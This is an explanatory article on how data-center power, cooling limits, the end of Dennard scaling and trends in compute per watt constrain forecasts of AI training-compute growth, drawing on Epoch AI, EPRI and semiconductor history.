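# How power density and cooling limits constrain forecasts of AI compute growth

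## What power density is and how it bears on the growth of computing

Power density is the power that equipment draws per unit of area or volume. For a computer, it is also the rate of heat output per unit of area or volume, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat. Engineers use the term for anything from a patch of silicon to a cabinet of servers to a whole building. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies train and run AI systems on very large numbers of chips set close together, and the amount of computation those chips do has grown several-fold a year. Forecasts that extend this growth assume that companies can supply the chips with enough electricity and remove the heat.

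### Power, heat and calculation

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. A 700-watt chip that runs for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours. For data centers, the usual units are the kilowatt (a thousand watts), the megawatt (a million) and the gigawatt (GW, a billion). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a 1 GW site draws enough power to serve around a million US homes.

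Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, because the chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. A computer that uses 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity emits 1 kilowatt-hour of heat, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, so its power use also determines how much cooling it needs. Chip makers publish a thermal design power (TDP), the heat in watts that a chip's cooling must be able to remove, and analysts use the same number to estimate the electricity the chip draws. A chip's peak draw can exceed its TDP, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the research group Epoch AI. TDP is still a fair proxy for the power a chip can sustain under heavy load.

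Compute is the amount of calculation done or available. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one elementary sum on numbers that a computer holds in a form of scientific notation. People use "compute" both for a total, in FLOP, and for a rate, in FLOP per second, and it pays to check which one a forecast means. The chips that matter are accelerators, chips built for AI calculation, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells or Google's TPUs. Because accelerators differ a good deal, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia GPU that began shipping in late 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets one H100-equivalent at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, using numbers stored in 8 bits. The H100 has a TDP of 700 watts, so it performs about 2.8 trillion FLOP for each joule. That ratio is its compute per watt. (FLOP per second per watt and FLOP per joule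 are the same quantity, since a watt is a joule per second.)

Heat flux is power density measured across a surface, in watts per square centimetre. A chip that sheds 1,000 watts through 10 square centimetres has an average heat flux of 100 watts per square centimetre. For a rack, or cabinet of servers, the usual measure is rack density, the number of kilowatts it draws. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a non-AI data center. The rack is a little over 2 metres tall and covers around half a square metre of floor, so it draws roughly 100 kilowatts per cubic metre. Designers accept this concentration of heat because chips that sit close together can exchange data quickly.

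### Four factors between a power supply and useful calculation

A simple identity connects the electricity a site can draw to the calculation it delivers:

delivered compute = facility power × share reaching the accelerators × compute per watt × utilisation

Facility power is all the power a site draws. IT power is the part that feeds computing equipment, and the rest goes to cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1.0 means no overhead. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), defines PUE as a ratio of energy totals, which makes it an average over time. Anyone sizing a grid connection needs the ratio at full load, or peak PUE, which is somewhat higher because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days.

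Cooling and losses account for only part of the power that doesn't reach the accelerators. Servers also contain ordinary processors (CPUs), network cards and drives, and outside the servers there are switches and management computers. Epoch AI estimates that in a data center full of GB200 systems at peak operation, total server power is 1.53 times GPU power, total IT power is 1.14 times server power, and facility power is 1.4 times IT power. Facility power is therefore about 2.44 times GPU power, so a 1 GW site would have about 410 MW for its GPUs.

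| Power goes to | Ratio | Used at this step | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling, conversion losses, lighting | 1.4 | 286 MW | 714 MW |
| IT equipment outside the servers | 1.14 | 88 MW | 627 MW |
| Everything in the servers except GPUs | 1.53 | 217 MW | 410 MW |

So about 410 megawatts reach the GPUs. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers*, a 2026 paper on cooling the GB200, gives each GPU's TDP as 1,200 watts, so 410 megawatts can power roughly 340,000 of them.

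Some of the 217 megawatts in the bottom row goes to CPUs, switches, network cards and drives. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists 36 CPUs and nine trays of switches in each rack alongside the 72 GPUs, with network cards and drives in each of the 18 computing trays. At 300 watts each, the CPUs use less than a quarter of the rack's non-GPU power.

The 2.44 multiplier roughly matches the plans for a real project. It predicts about 410,000 Blackwell GPUs (the GB200's generation) at OpenAI's 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and EPRI reports plans for 400,000. Nvidia's reference design provides weaker evidence. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allots 1.2 megawatts to eight racks, or 2,083 watts of IT power per GPU. Epoch AI's first two ratios give 2,093 watts, but Epoch AI took one of them, 1.14, from the same design.

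The peak PUE is the least certain factor. Epoch AI averaged two industry figures, 1.44 and 1.35, to get its 1.4. Its more recent methodology keeps 1.4 as a default but assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon. With 1.2, the combined ratio falls to 2.09 and the same gigawatt supports about 400,000 GPUs. The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI now tracks have 19.6 GW of facility power for 15.1 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3. The server ratio also varies by hardware generation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses 1.82 for the older H100 servers, compared with the GB200 figure of 1.53.

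The site with the most power doesn't necessarily have the most compute, because sites differ in compute per watt. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, but credits it with 818,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 50% more compute per watt.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that a real job achieves. Large training runs manage 30–40 percent, by EPRI's figures, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. (This is a different thing from electrical load. Epoch AI puts the average draw of AI data centers at 60–80 percent of capacity, and a chip that is waiting still uses power.)

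At an early stage of construction, Abilene had 288 megawatts of facility power and about 255,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's records. At that ratio, a 1 GW site would have about 880,000 H100-equivalents, with a theoretical peak of 1.75 × 10^21 FLOP per second. At 30–40 percent utilisation, a 100-day training run using the whole site would perform around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly ten times what xAI used for its Grok 4 model in 2025. This estimate is probably somewhat high, since EPRI warns that training with 8-bit numbers may lower utilisation.

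### Growth factors multiply

Because the identity is a product, the annual growth factors of its terms multiply. If facility power doubles in a year and compute per watt rises by 40 percent, with the other two factors unchanged, delivered compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. If a source instead gives a doubling time of d months, the annual growth factor is 2^(12/d), which is 2 for a doubling time of 12 months and 4 for 6 months.

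EPRI calculates in the other direction, from the growth of training compute to the power that future runs will need. The calculation includes the length of a run, because total compute also depends on it. If each year training compute grows fourfold, runs get 26 percent longer and chips get 40 percent more efficient, power must grow by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27, a year.

The identity always holds but, as EPRI acknowledges, it doesn't determine which factor changes in response to another. If developers can buy all the power they want, more efficient chips reduce the power they need. If power is the constraint, more efficient chips give them more compute from the same supply, and their power draw doesn't change. Two forecasters can agree on every number in the identity and still disagree about which case applies.

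Two of the four factors also have little room left. The share of power reaching the accelerators cannot exceed 1, so raising it could multiply compute by at most 2.44, and no real site could reach that limit because GPUs need the equipment around them. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent, which is about 2.5 times the level in today's better runs. Reaching both limits would supply about 16 months of growth at fourfold a year. Growth beyond that has to come from more power or more compute per watt.

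### Three limits and three effects

Arguments about whether power will limit AI often mix three separate questions: how much power fits in a given space, how much power there is in total, and how fast suppliers can add more.

GPU racks take up little space. The 340,000 GPUs in the 1 GW example fill about 4,700 racks, which would cover a third of a soccer field without the aisles between them. Epoch AI notes that the Abilene site covers 3.5 square kilometres, more than a thousand times the footprint of the GPU racks it would hold at 1.2 GW. If engineers could not cool a rack at 130 kilowatts, they could put half as many chips in each rack and buy twice as many racks. They would have to pay for a bigger building and longer cables, and the chips would exchange data more slowly. These drawbacks would be inconvenient, and serious for some kinds of work, but they need not reduce the number of chips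 in the world.

How much total power supply constrains AI depends on the country. Epoch AI estimates that 30 GW of AI data centers would take about 5 percent of US power generation and about 90 percent of Britain's. A single site reaches its limit much sooner than a country does. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, though he expects companies that outgrow one site to link several by fiber-optic cable.

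Slow delivery of power can limit the growth of computing even where total supply is ample. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 36 months as the time to build a data center and 5 to 10 years as the usual timeline for the power grid. A region with plenty of fuel and land may still be unable to connect a new site for most of a decade.

Any of these limits can affect growth in one of three ways. It can set a ceiling that no amount of money or time will overcome, raise the cost of each additional unit of compute, or cause a delay.

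Harder cooling and wiring would add relatively little to the total cost of a data centre, because chips are so expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to construction, including electrical and cooling plant. If construction became 50 percent more expensive, the total would rise by about 16 percent. Operating costs matter even less. When the Abilene data centre had 206 megawatts of IT power, Epoch AI estimated its capital cost at $7.8 billion and its yearly operating cost at $186 million, including energy, labour, taxes and maintenance.

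Delays need more care, because a delay and a change of trend can look alike for years. A trend bends when its annual growth factor falls and stays lower. If compute is growing fourfold a year and every project slips once by twelve months, compute is a quarter of the old forecast from then on but still grows fourfold a year, so the trend has shifted without bending. If instead nothing slips but the growth factor drops from 4 to 3 and stays there, compute is also about a quarter of the old forecast after five years, but only 6 percent of it after ten.

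A recurring delay can also pull growth below an exponential trend. Suppose an industry with 10 GW of data centers can connect only 10 GW more each year. Its power grows by a factor of 2 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.33 in the third. Growth is linear instead of exponential, even though total power has no ceiling and the wait for any particular gigawatt is no longer in the third year than in the first.

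## What happened when shrinking transistors stopped holding power density constant

Chipmakers have already run into one limit on power density. For about thirty years, they followed a rule of transistor design under which they could put more transistors on a chip and run them faster without, in theory, increasing the heat given off per square centimetre. The rule stopped working in the early 2000s, and processors' clock speeds levelled off soon afterwards. Engineers made specific forecasts of how this would affect computing, and enough time has passed to check them.

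### Dennard scaling

A transistor on a chip is a switch: a voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns a current on or off. Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the supply voltage. Multiplying by the number of switches per second gives the circuit's dynamic power:

P = activity × C × V² × f

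Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Activity is the share of clock cycles in which the circuit switches.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, k. Capacitance (C) is proportional to area divided by insulation thickness. Area falls by a factor of k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. Current also falls by k. Switching time is the charge that has to move (C × V, down by k²) divided by the current, so it falls by k and the clock can run k times faster. Power per transistor is proportional to C × V² × clock frequency, so it falls by k². Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of the area, so power density stays the same. They concluded that "the cooling problem is essentially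 unchanged" however many more circuits a chip holds.

"Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions" (1974) tested a scaling factor of five by comparing transistors with gate insulation 100 nanometres thick to smaller ones with insulation 20 nanometres thick. The two sets of measurements nearly matched when the voltage and current scales for the smaller transistors were divided by five.

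The 1974 rules became a roadmap for the semiconductor industry, according to *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007). The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical k for one generation of chips. That means twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times faster, for the same power. The energy of one switch, C × V², falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.7. With a new generation every two years, compute per watt would rise by about two thirds a year, even if processor designs didn't improve.

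All of this depends on the voltage. If it stays fixed while transistors keep shrinking, the results are quite different:

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per unit area | k² | k² | k² |
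| Power density | 1 | k² | k |

At k = 1.4, power density doubles every generation if the clock speed keeps rising and grows by 40 percent if it doesn't. After two generations at a fixed clock speed, the same area has four times as many transistors, each using half the power, so it gives off twice the heat. If the cooling can't remove that heat, half the transistors have to sit idle, or all of them have to run more slowly.

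### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through, and lowering the threshold increases this leakage exponentially. The rate of increase depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues recognized this in 1974. They wrote that designers of room-temperature devices would have to accept it, and they worried mainly about its effect on memory chips.

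Lowering a transistor's threshold voltage increases its leakage exponentially. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 retrospective by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, estimates that cutting leakage by a factor of 100 takes about 160 millivolts of extra threshold, or 80 millivolts for each factor of ten. It puts the optimal level of leakage at about 30 percent of switching power. In one of its worked examples, the threshold is 183 millivolts. Another step of Dennard scaling would divide that by 1.4, lowering the threshold by 52 millivolts and raising leakage from 30 percent of switching power to roughly 135 percent.

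Designers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage, but a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two, so the chip would slow down. They mostly left both unchanged. Hardavellas (2012) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* that transistor counts rose tenfold in a decade while supply voltage fell by only 30 percent. If Dennard scaling alone had produced that increase, the square of the supply voltage would have fallen by a factor of ten rather than two.

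Chips also ran hot for reasons other than leakage. Horowitz and colleagues note that supply voltage had stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, so the industry followed Dennard's rules closely for only about a decade. Power density kept rising even during that decade, and they put the total increase at thirtyfold. Designers were doubling clock frequency each generation, although faster transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of only 1.4. They got the rest largely by dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps, which raised both performance and heat.

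In 2004 Intel dropped Tejas, its planned successor to the Pentium 4 line, and turned to chips with several processors, or cores. According to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, Paul Otellini, then Intel's president, said the company would otherwise have hit a "power wall". "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W," he said. Clock speeds and chip power both levelled off, and the National Research Council names power as the main reason growth in clock speeds slowed. Growth in the speed of a single processor, which had been more than 50 percent a year for 16 years, also slowed sharply.

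Physics sets the leakage current at a given threshold voltage and temperature, so spending more money does not reduce it. The limit on watts per chip was mostly economic, because a desktop computer that needed an elaborate cooling system would have been hard to sell.

### Gelsinger's warning

In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then chief technology officer of Intel's architecture group, told a chip-design conference that the industry could not continue on its current path. In the accompanying paper, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), he projected existing trends to 2008, with transistor counts and clock frequency each doubling every two years, chip area growing 14 percent every two years, and voltage falling only slightly. He called the resulting power "prohibitively large for any practical application."

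The famous version of the warning comes from what he told journalists before the talk. "By 2010 we'll have thermal densities that are greater than a nuclear reactor," he said, according to IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) added that chips would be as hot as the surface of the sun by 2015 if designs stayed on their current path. That wording confuses heat flux with temperature. The chart behind the comparison, which Zhirnov (2003) reproduced, uses watts per square centimetre and marks the levels for a hot plate, a reactor, a rocket nozzle and the sun. A chip can have a very high heat flux and stay at 80°C if the heat is removed fast enough.

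No chip came near the sun, whose surface emits about 6,300 watts per square centimetre. The cores of a high-end Intel processor from around 2008 gave off about 113, going by the 125 watts and 111 square millimetres in the dark silicon study below. A magazine article from the same spring, Corcoran (2001), warned that the most powerful processors could use over 1,000 watts by 2004 if nobody rethought their design. Processors of 2004 used around a tenth of that. (Thousand-watt chips did eventually arrive, about twenty years late and with much more silicon to spread the heat over.)

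Gelsinger was right to warn about what would happen if clock speeds kept doubling, since they stopped doubling because of the problem he described. He also recommended putting several processors on one chip and using special-purpose circuits for demanding tasks, and the industry adopted both.

For 2010, he himself forecast chips with a billion transistors, a clock speed of 20 to 30 GHz and a trillion operations per second. The transistor count was about right. Intel's desktop processors of 2010 ran at 3 to 4 GHz, so the clock forecast was at least five times too high. It was close to the trend he had just ruled out, because going from the 1 GHz of early 2001 to 30 GHz by 2010 takes nearly five doublings in nine years. Graphics chips did reach a trillion operations per second by 2010, using hundreds of simple cores running at under 2 GHz.

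### The dark silicon forecast

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) argued in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* that adding cores could not replace raising the clock speed for long, because chips would soon have more transistors than they could power at once. "Dark silicon" is the part of a chip that has to stay switched off.

"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" combined three models. A device model projected the speed and power of transistors down to the 8-nanometre generation, using either the industry's official roadmap or more cautious projections. A core model, built from data on real processors, gave the smallest area and lowest power needed for a given speed. A chip model then assembled cores into CPU-like and GPU-like designs and estimated how fast they would run twelve standard parallel programs. The cores had a fixed budget of 125 watts and 111 square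 millimetres, which matched a four-core Intel chip of the time. The chip model added cores until area or power ran out, or until doubling their number would raise performance by less than 10 percent. It counted any leftover area as dark.

Under the industry roadmap's projections, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. The average speedup by 2024 would be 7.9 times, compared with 32 times if performance doubled every generation. Under more cautious projections, the speedup would be 3.7 times. A version of the abstract on Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues' website gives the same 7.9-times speedup but higher dark shares, of 25 percent at 22 nanometres and more than 70 percent at 8.

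Power limits explained only part of the dark area on chips. Much of it was dark because the software could not make use of more cores. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the gain from adding cores. If 75 percent of the work can run in parallel, no number of cores will make the program more than four times faster. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still gained no more than tenfold.

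The forecast for ordinary programs has held up fairly well. Hennessey's (2020) lecture slides list Amdahl's law as having ended the "easy" multicore era. The cautious scenario was also more accurate on clock speed, implying about 4 GHz at 8 nanometres, compared with about 12 GHz in the roadmap. The dark share is hard to check because chipmakers don't publish it. Chipmakers also had alternatives to leaving cores off. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) objected within months of the study, in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*. Horowitz and colleagues had already explained that two units at half speed use less energy than one at full speed, and Gelsinger had pointed out that memory needs about a tenth of the power of logic.

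As a guide to computing in general, the forecast failed on three assumptions:

- **The power and area budget.** A limit of 125 watts looked sensible in 2011, when the National Research Council called 130 watts "the physical limit for air cooling." Manufacturers now sell air-cooled servers full of 700-watt H100s.
- **The choice of programs.** GPU-like designs did worse than CPU-like ones in the study, with an average speedup of 2.7 times, because most of the programs couldn't keep so many small cores busy. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried ray tracing, a highly parallel graphics task, the best design had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent dark silicon. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and in this respect it is much more like ray tracing.
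- **The absence of specialised circuits.** Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that their model left these out. The National Research Council, writing in the same year, thought them a promising way around the power limit.

### What replaced faster clocks

Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected data on more than 4,000 processors and found that GPU performance was still rising, thanks to higher frequencies, higher thermal design power and larger chips. GPUs had room to speed up because they had started from much lower clock speeds than CPUs. If a chip's power rises in proportion to its area, it gives off more heat in total but no more per square centimetre.

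Two Nvidia chips show how much each route contributed. The GTX 580, a 512-core graphics chip from 2010, could perform about 1.6 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and had a TDP of 244 watts. The H100 can perform 67 trillion of these operations per second with its general-purpose circuits. Its circuits that only multiply matrices can perform 1,979 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers, which need far smaller multipliers. Peak speed therefore rose about 1,250-fold in twelve years. Higher power accounts for a factor of 2.9, more 32-bit calculation per watt for about 15, and specialised circuits with lower precision for about 30. These are theoretical peaks, and only programs that can use matrix circuits and tolerate 8-bit numbers can gain the factor of 30.

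### How much the precedent proves

The optimistic reading is that engineers always find a way around heat. The worry dates back at least to 1965, when Gordon Moore asked in the article that gave rise to Moore's law whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components. *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a keynote at the Hot Chips industry conference, quotes him under the heading "Power challenges are neither new nor fundamental." Chips did hit a power crisis in the 1980s, when they went from about 1 watt to over 10, and manufacturers solved it by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power.

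But CMOS dated from 1963, so a solution to that crisis was available when they needed it. Nothing comparable was available in 2004, and chips are still CMOS today. Many of the proposed replacements also control electrons with a thermal barrier, as the National Research Council pointed out, so they would run into power limits of their own. Computing kept growing because chips shifted to doing more work in parallel. Programs that had to run one step after another gained little from this, and single-processor performance never regained its old growth rate. Someone forecasting in 2001 would therefore have needed to know whether single-processor performance or overall computing growth mattered.

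Some of the replacements can't be repeated indefinitely. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers halved the length twice, and three more halvings would leave a single bit. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argue in *The Accelerator Wall* that specialisation has limits too, because much of its benefit comes from making good use of a growing supply of transistors, and returns will diminish as that supply stagnates.

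The biggest difference from the 2000s is that chipmakers could then improve performance partly by letting chips draw more power. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a policy paper from a Washington think tank, argues that power supply now limits how fast new AI compute can come online. It offers little measurement to support this. If it is right, larger chips and higher wattages don't help, because they use more of the scarce power. The H100 would still have been about 430 times better per watt than the GTX 580. But the 2.9-fold increase in power is for a single chip, and companies have also bought vastly more chips, all of which need electricity.

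## How much computing a watt buys, and how far that can improve

Compute per watt rose 430-fold from the GTX 580 to the H100, or by a factor of 1.66 a year. Without the matrix circuits and shorter numbers, it would have risen by a factor of only 1.25 a year. Published trends disagree for much the same reason, so anyone who uses one in a forecast needs to know which improvements it already includes.

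### Measured trends

In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing through 2030, Epoch AI used a growth rate for compute per watt of 1.28 times a year from 2010 to 2024, or a doubling every 2.8 years. It got this rate by extending its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which found that the 32-bit compute per watt of 43 widely used accelerators doubled every 3.0 years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a higher rate of 1.4 times a year, and its *AI energy use* still gave roughly the same rate in 2026.

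The higher rate covers only the leading GPUs and TPUs, and it compares them on 16-bit arithmetic in matrix circuits. The lower rate is based on a 32-bit series, which doesn't reflect those circuits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives two inconsistent rates, "roughly 40%" a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29 percent a year. Its example is closer to 29 percent. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of about 32 percent a year.

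Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found faster progress, with 16-bit performance doubling every 1.43 years, or growing 62 percent a year, while power per chip took about 15 years to double. Dividing performance growth by power growth suggests that compute per watt grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Epoch AI puts 16-bit performance growth at only 36 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute gaps like this to studies that give weight to seldom-used chips and put matrix circuits in a separate series, which hides the jump in performance when those circuits arrived. They also criticize "Huang's law", a popular rule about Nvidia's progress, for comparing older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits, which nearly doubles the apparent rate.

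Including the jump in a forecast means assuming that an equally large gain will happen again, though it's fair to include it in a history of GPUs. For forecasts, 1.3 to 1.4 times a year looks like the safer basis.

The choice between 1.28 and 1.4 times a year matters less if the forecaster treats shorter numbers consistently. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI used a factor of 4 for better hardware by 2030, then multiplied it by 2 because it expected training to move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The combined eightfold gain over six years is 1.41 times a year, which matches the higher rate. Without the factor for shorter numbers, 1.28 times a year gives a 4.4-fold gain in six years and 1.4 gives 7.5-fold, so a developer would need 1.7 times as much power to do the same computation at the lower rate.

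### Where the gains came from

Nvidia added matrix circuits, which it calls tensor cores, to its data center GPUs in 2017. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each of the first tensor cores did 64 of these multiply-and-add steps per cycle, enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third. Each number in the two multiplied matrices is used in four multiplications, so the core can read 32 numbers instead of 128.

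The H100's speeds in different number formats give a rough idea of how much tensor cores and smaller formats have raised compute per watt. Epoch AI found that, compared with its ordinary 32-bit speed, the chip is about 7 times faster when its tensor cores use a 19-bit format, 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers and 30 times faster with 8-bit ones. Since the chip's power limit is the same in each case, compute per watt rises by about the same factors. Tensor cores and the 19-bit format together account for a factor of 7, and the two further steps for a factor of 2 each. Most accelerators gain less than the H100, averaging 5, 8 and 13 times. Chips that already do their matrix arithmetic on tensor cores can't gain the factor of 7 again.

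Efficiency gains from using shorter numbers are also nearly exhausted. Shorter numbers save energy because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving their length cuts the work to about a quarter. The energy for moving a number falls only by half. Measured gains in speed are closer to a factor of 2 per halving, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below today's 8-bit and 4-bit formats. In 2024 it was unclear whether 4-bit training would be useful, and Epoch AI assumed in its forecast that it wouldn't be. Nvidia now quotes 4-bit training speeds for its Rubin GPUs. If developers adopt the format, they can gain about another factor of 2 over 8-bit training, but they probably can't repeat that gain with an even shorter format.

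Transistors are still shrinking, although slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates falls from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. Wires are a bigger problem, because a chip has to charge them whenever it sends a signal, and their capacitance per centimetre stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. The roadmap projects no improvement for another 15 years.

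That leaves data movement, where there is much more to gain. Ho and colleagues collected these approximate energy costs, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 pJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1–10 pJ |
| Reading or writing one bit in main memory | 5 pJ |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much energy as 530 operations. A program has to reuse each number many times to save energy and to keep the chip busy, because the H100 can perform about 600 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one. This ratio is rising because memory bandwidth has doubled only about every four years in Epoch AI's data.

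In *AI+HW 2035*, a roadmap by academic and industry researchers, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. They recommend stacking memory and logic in the same package and doing some calculations inside the memory. They aim for a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency in ten years, or a doubling every year, with part of the gain coming from better algorithms. Quartz's *AI has a huge power problem. Solving it won't be easy* reports that AMD, Nvidia's main GPU rival, has a similarly ambitious goal of a 20-fold gain for whole racks by 2030. Both figures are targets, so they are weak evidence of how much efficiency will improve on the current path.

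Better memory and networking can also make a chip more useful without raising its peak FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. So a forecast of FLOP per watt may understate how much work a newer chip can do per watt.

### Physical limits

The best-known lower limit on the energy of computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory. The surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K (27°C), that is

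1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit. This comparison exaggerates the waste because a single operation involves many bits, but even switching one logic gate takes at least 10^-16 joules in the figures Ho and colleagues collected, or 35,000 times the limit.

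Some of the difference is unavoidable in any chip that has to be reliable. Heat makes electrons jump energy barriers at random, with a probability of roughly e^(-E/k_B T) for a barrier of height E. With a barrier 40 times k_B T, the chance of an error is about 4 in 10^18 per switch. At that rate, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors, a tenth of them switching in each cycle, would make about 60 errors a second. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage needs one or two orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit.

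Today's chips also lose the energy they store, because a circuit changes a bit from 1 to 0 by draining its charge to ground, which turns the energy into heat. Reversible or "adiabatic" circuits could in principle recover most of it, but chipmakers would need to redesign their devices substantially. Processors also contain far more than multipliers. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need around 5,000.

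Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how far ordinary chips could improve without such a redesign. They modelled the energy of one 4-bit operation as the sum of two terms:

E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × supply voltage²)

They left out leakage, because newer transistor designs have reduced it by orders of magnitude since the 2000s. For everything else they chose a wide range:

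| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Earlier theoretical estimates |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | From a bare multiplier to one with ten times the circuitry |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F | From a tenth of today's value to today's |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the gate spacing |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One per switch |
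| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

In the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4 bits. Assuming that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. They estimate a 50 percent chance that improvement will stop before that point.

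A 207-fold gain would take 16 years if efficiency grows 1.4 times a year, and 21 to 22 years if it grows 1.28 times. Counting from the H100's arrival in late 2022, efficiency would reach the ceiling around 2039 or 2044. But the model's estimate is uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction (one standard deviation), so the possible gain could also be about 40-fold or 1,000-fold. A 40-fold gain would take 11 years at the faster rate, and a 1,000-fold gain would take 28 at the slower one. Progress would probably slow well before it reached the ceiling.

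The estimated room for improvement depends heavily on the assumption about how energy scales with number length. The H100 gains only a factor of 2 going from 16 bits to 8, not the factor of 4 that the square rule implies. If energy rose in proportion to length, the same 4-bit ceiling would leave room for a more than 800-fold improvement at 16 bits.

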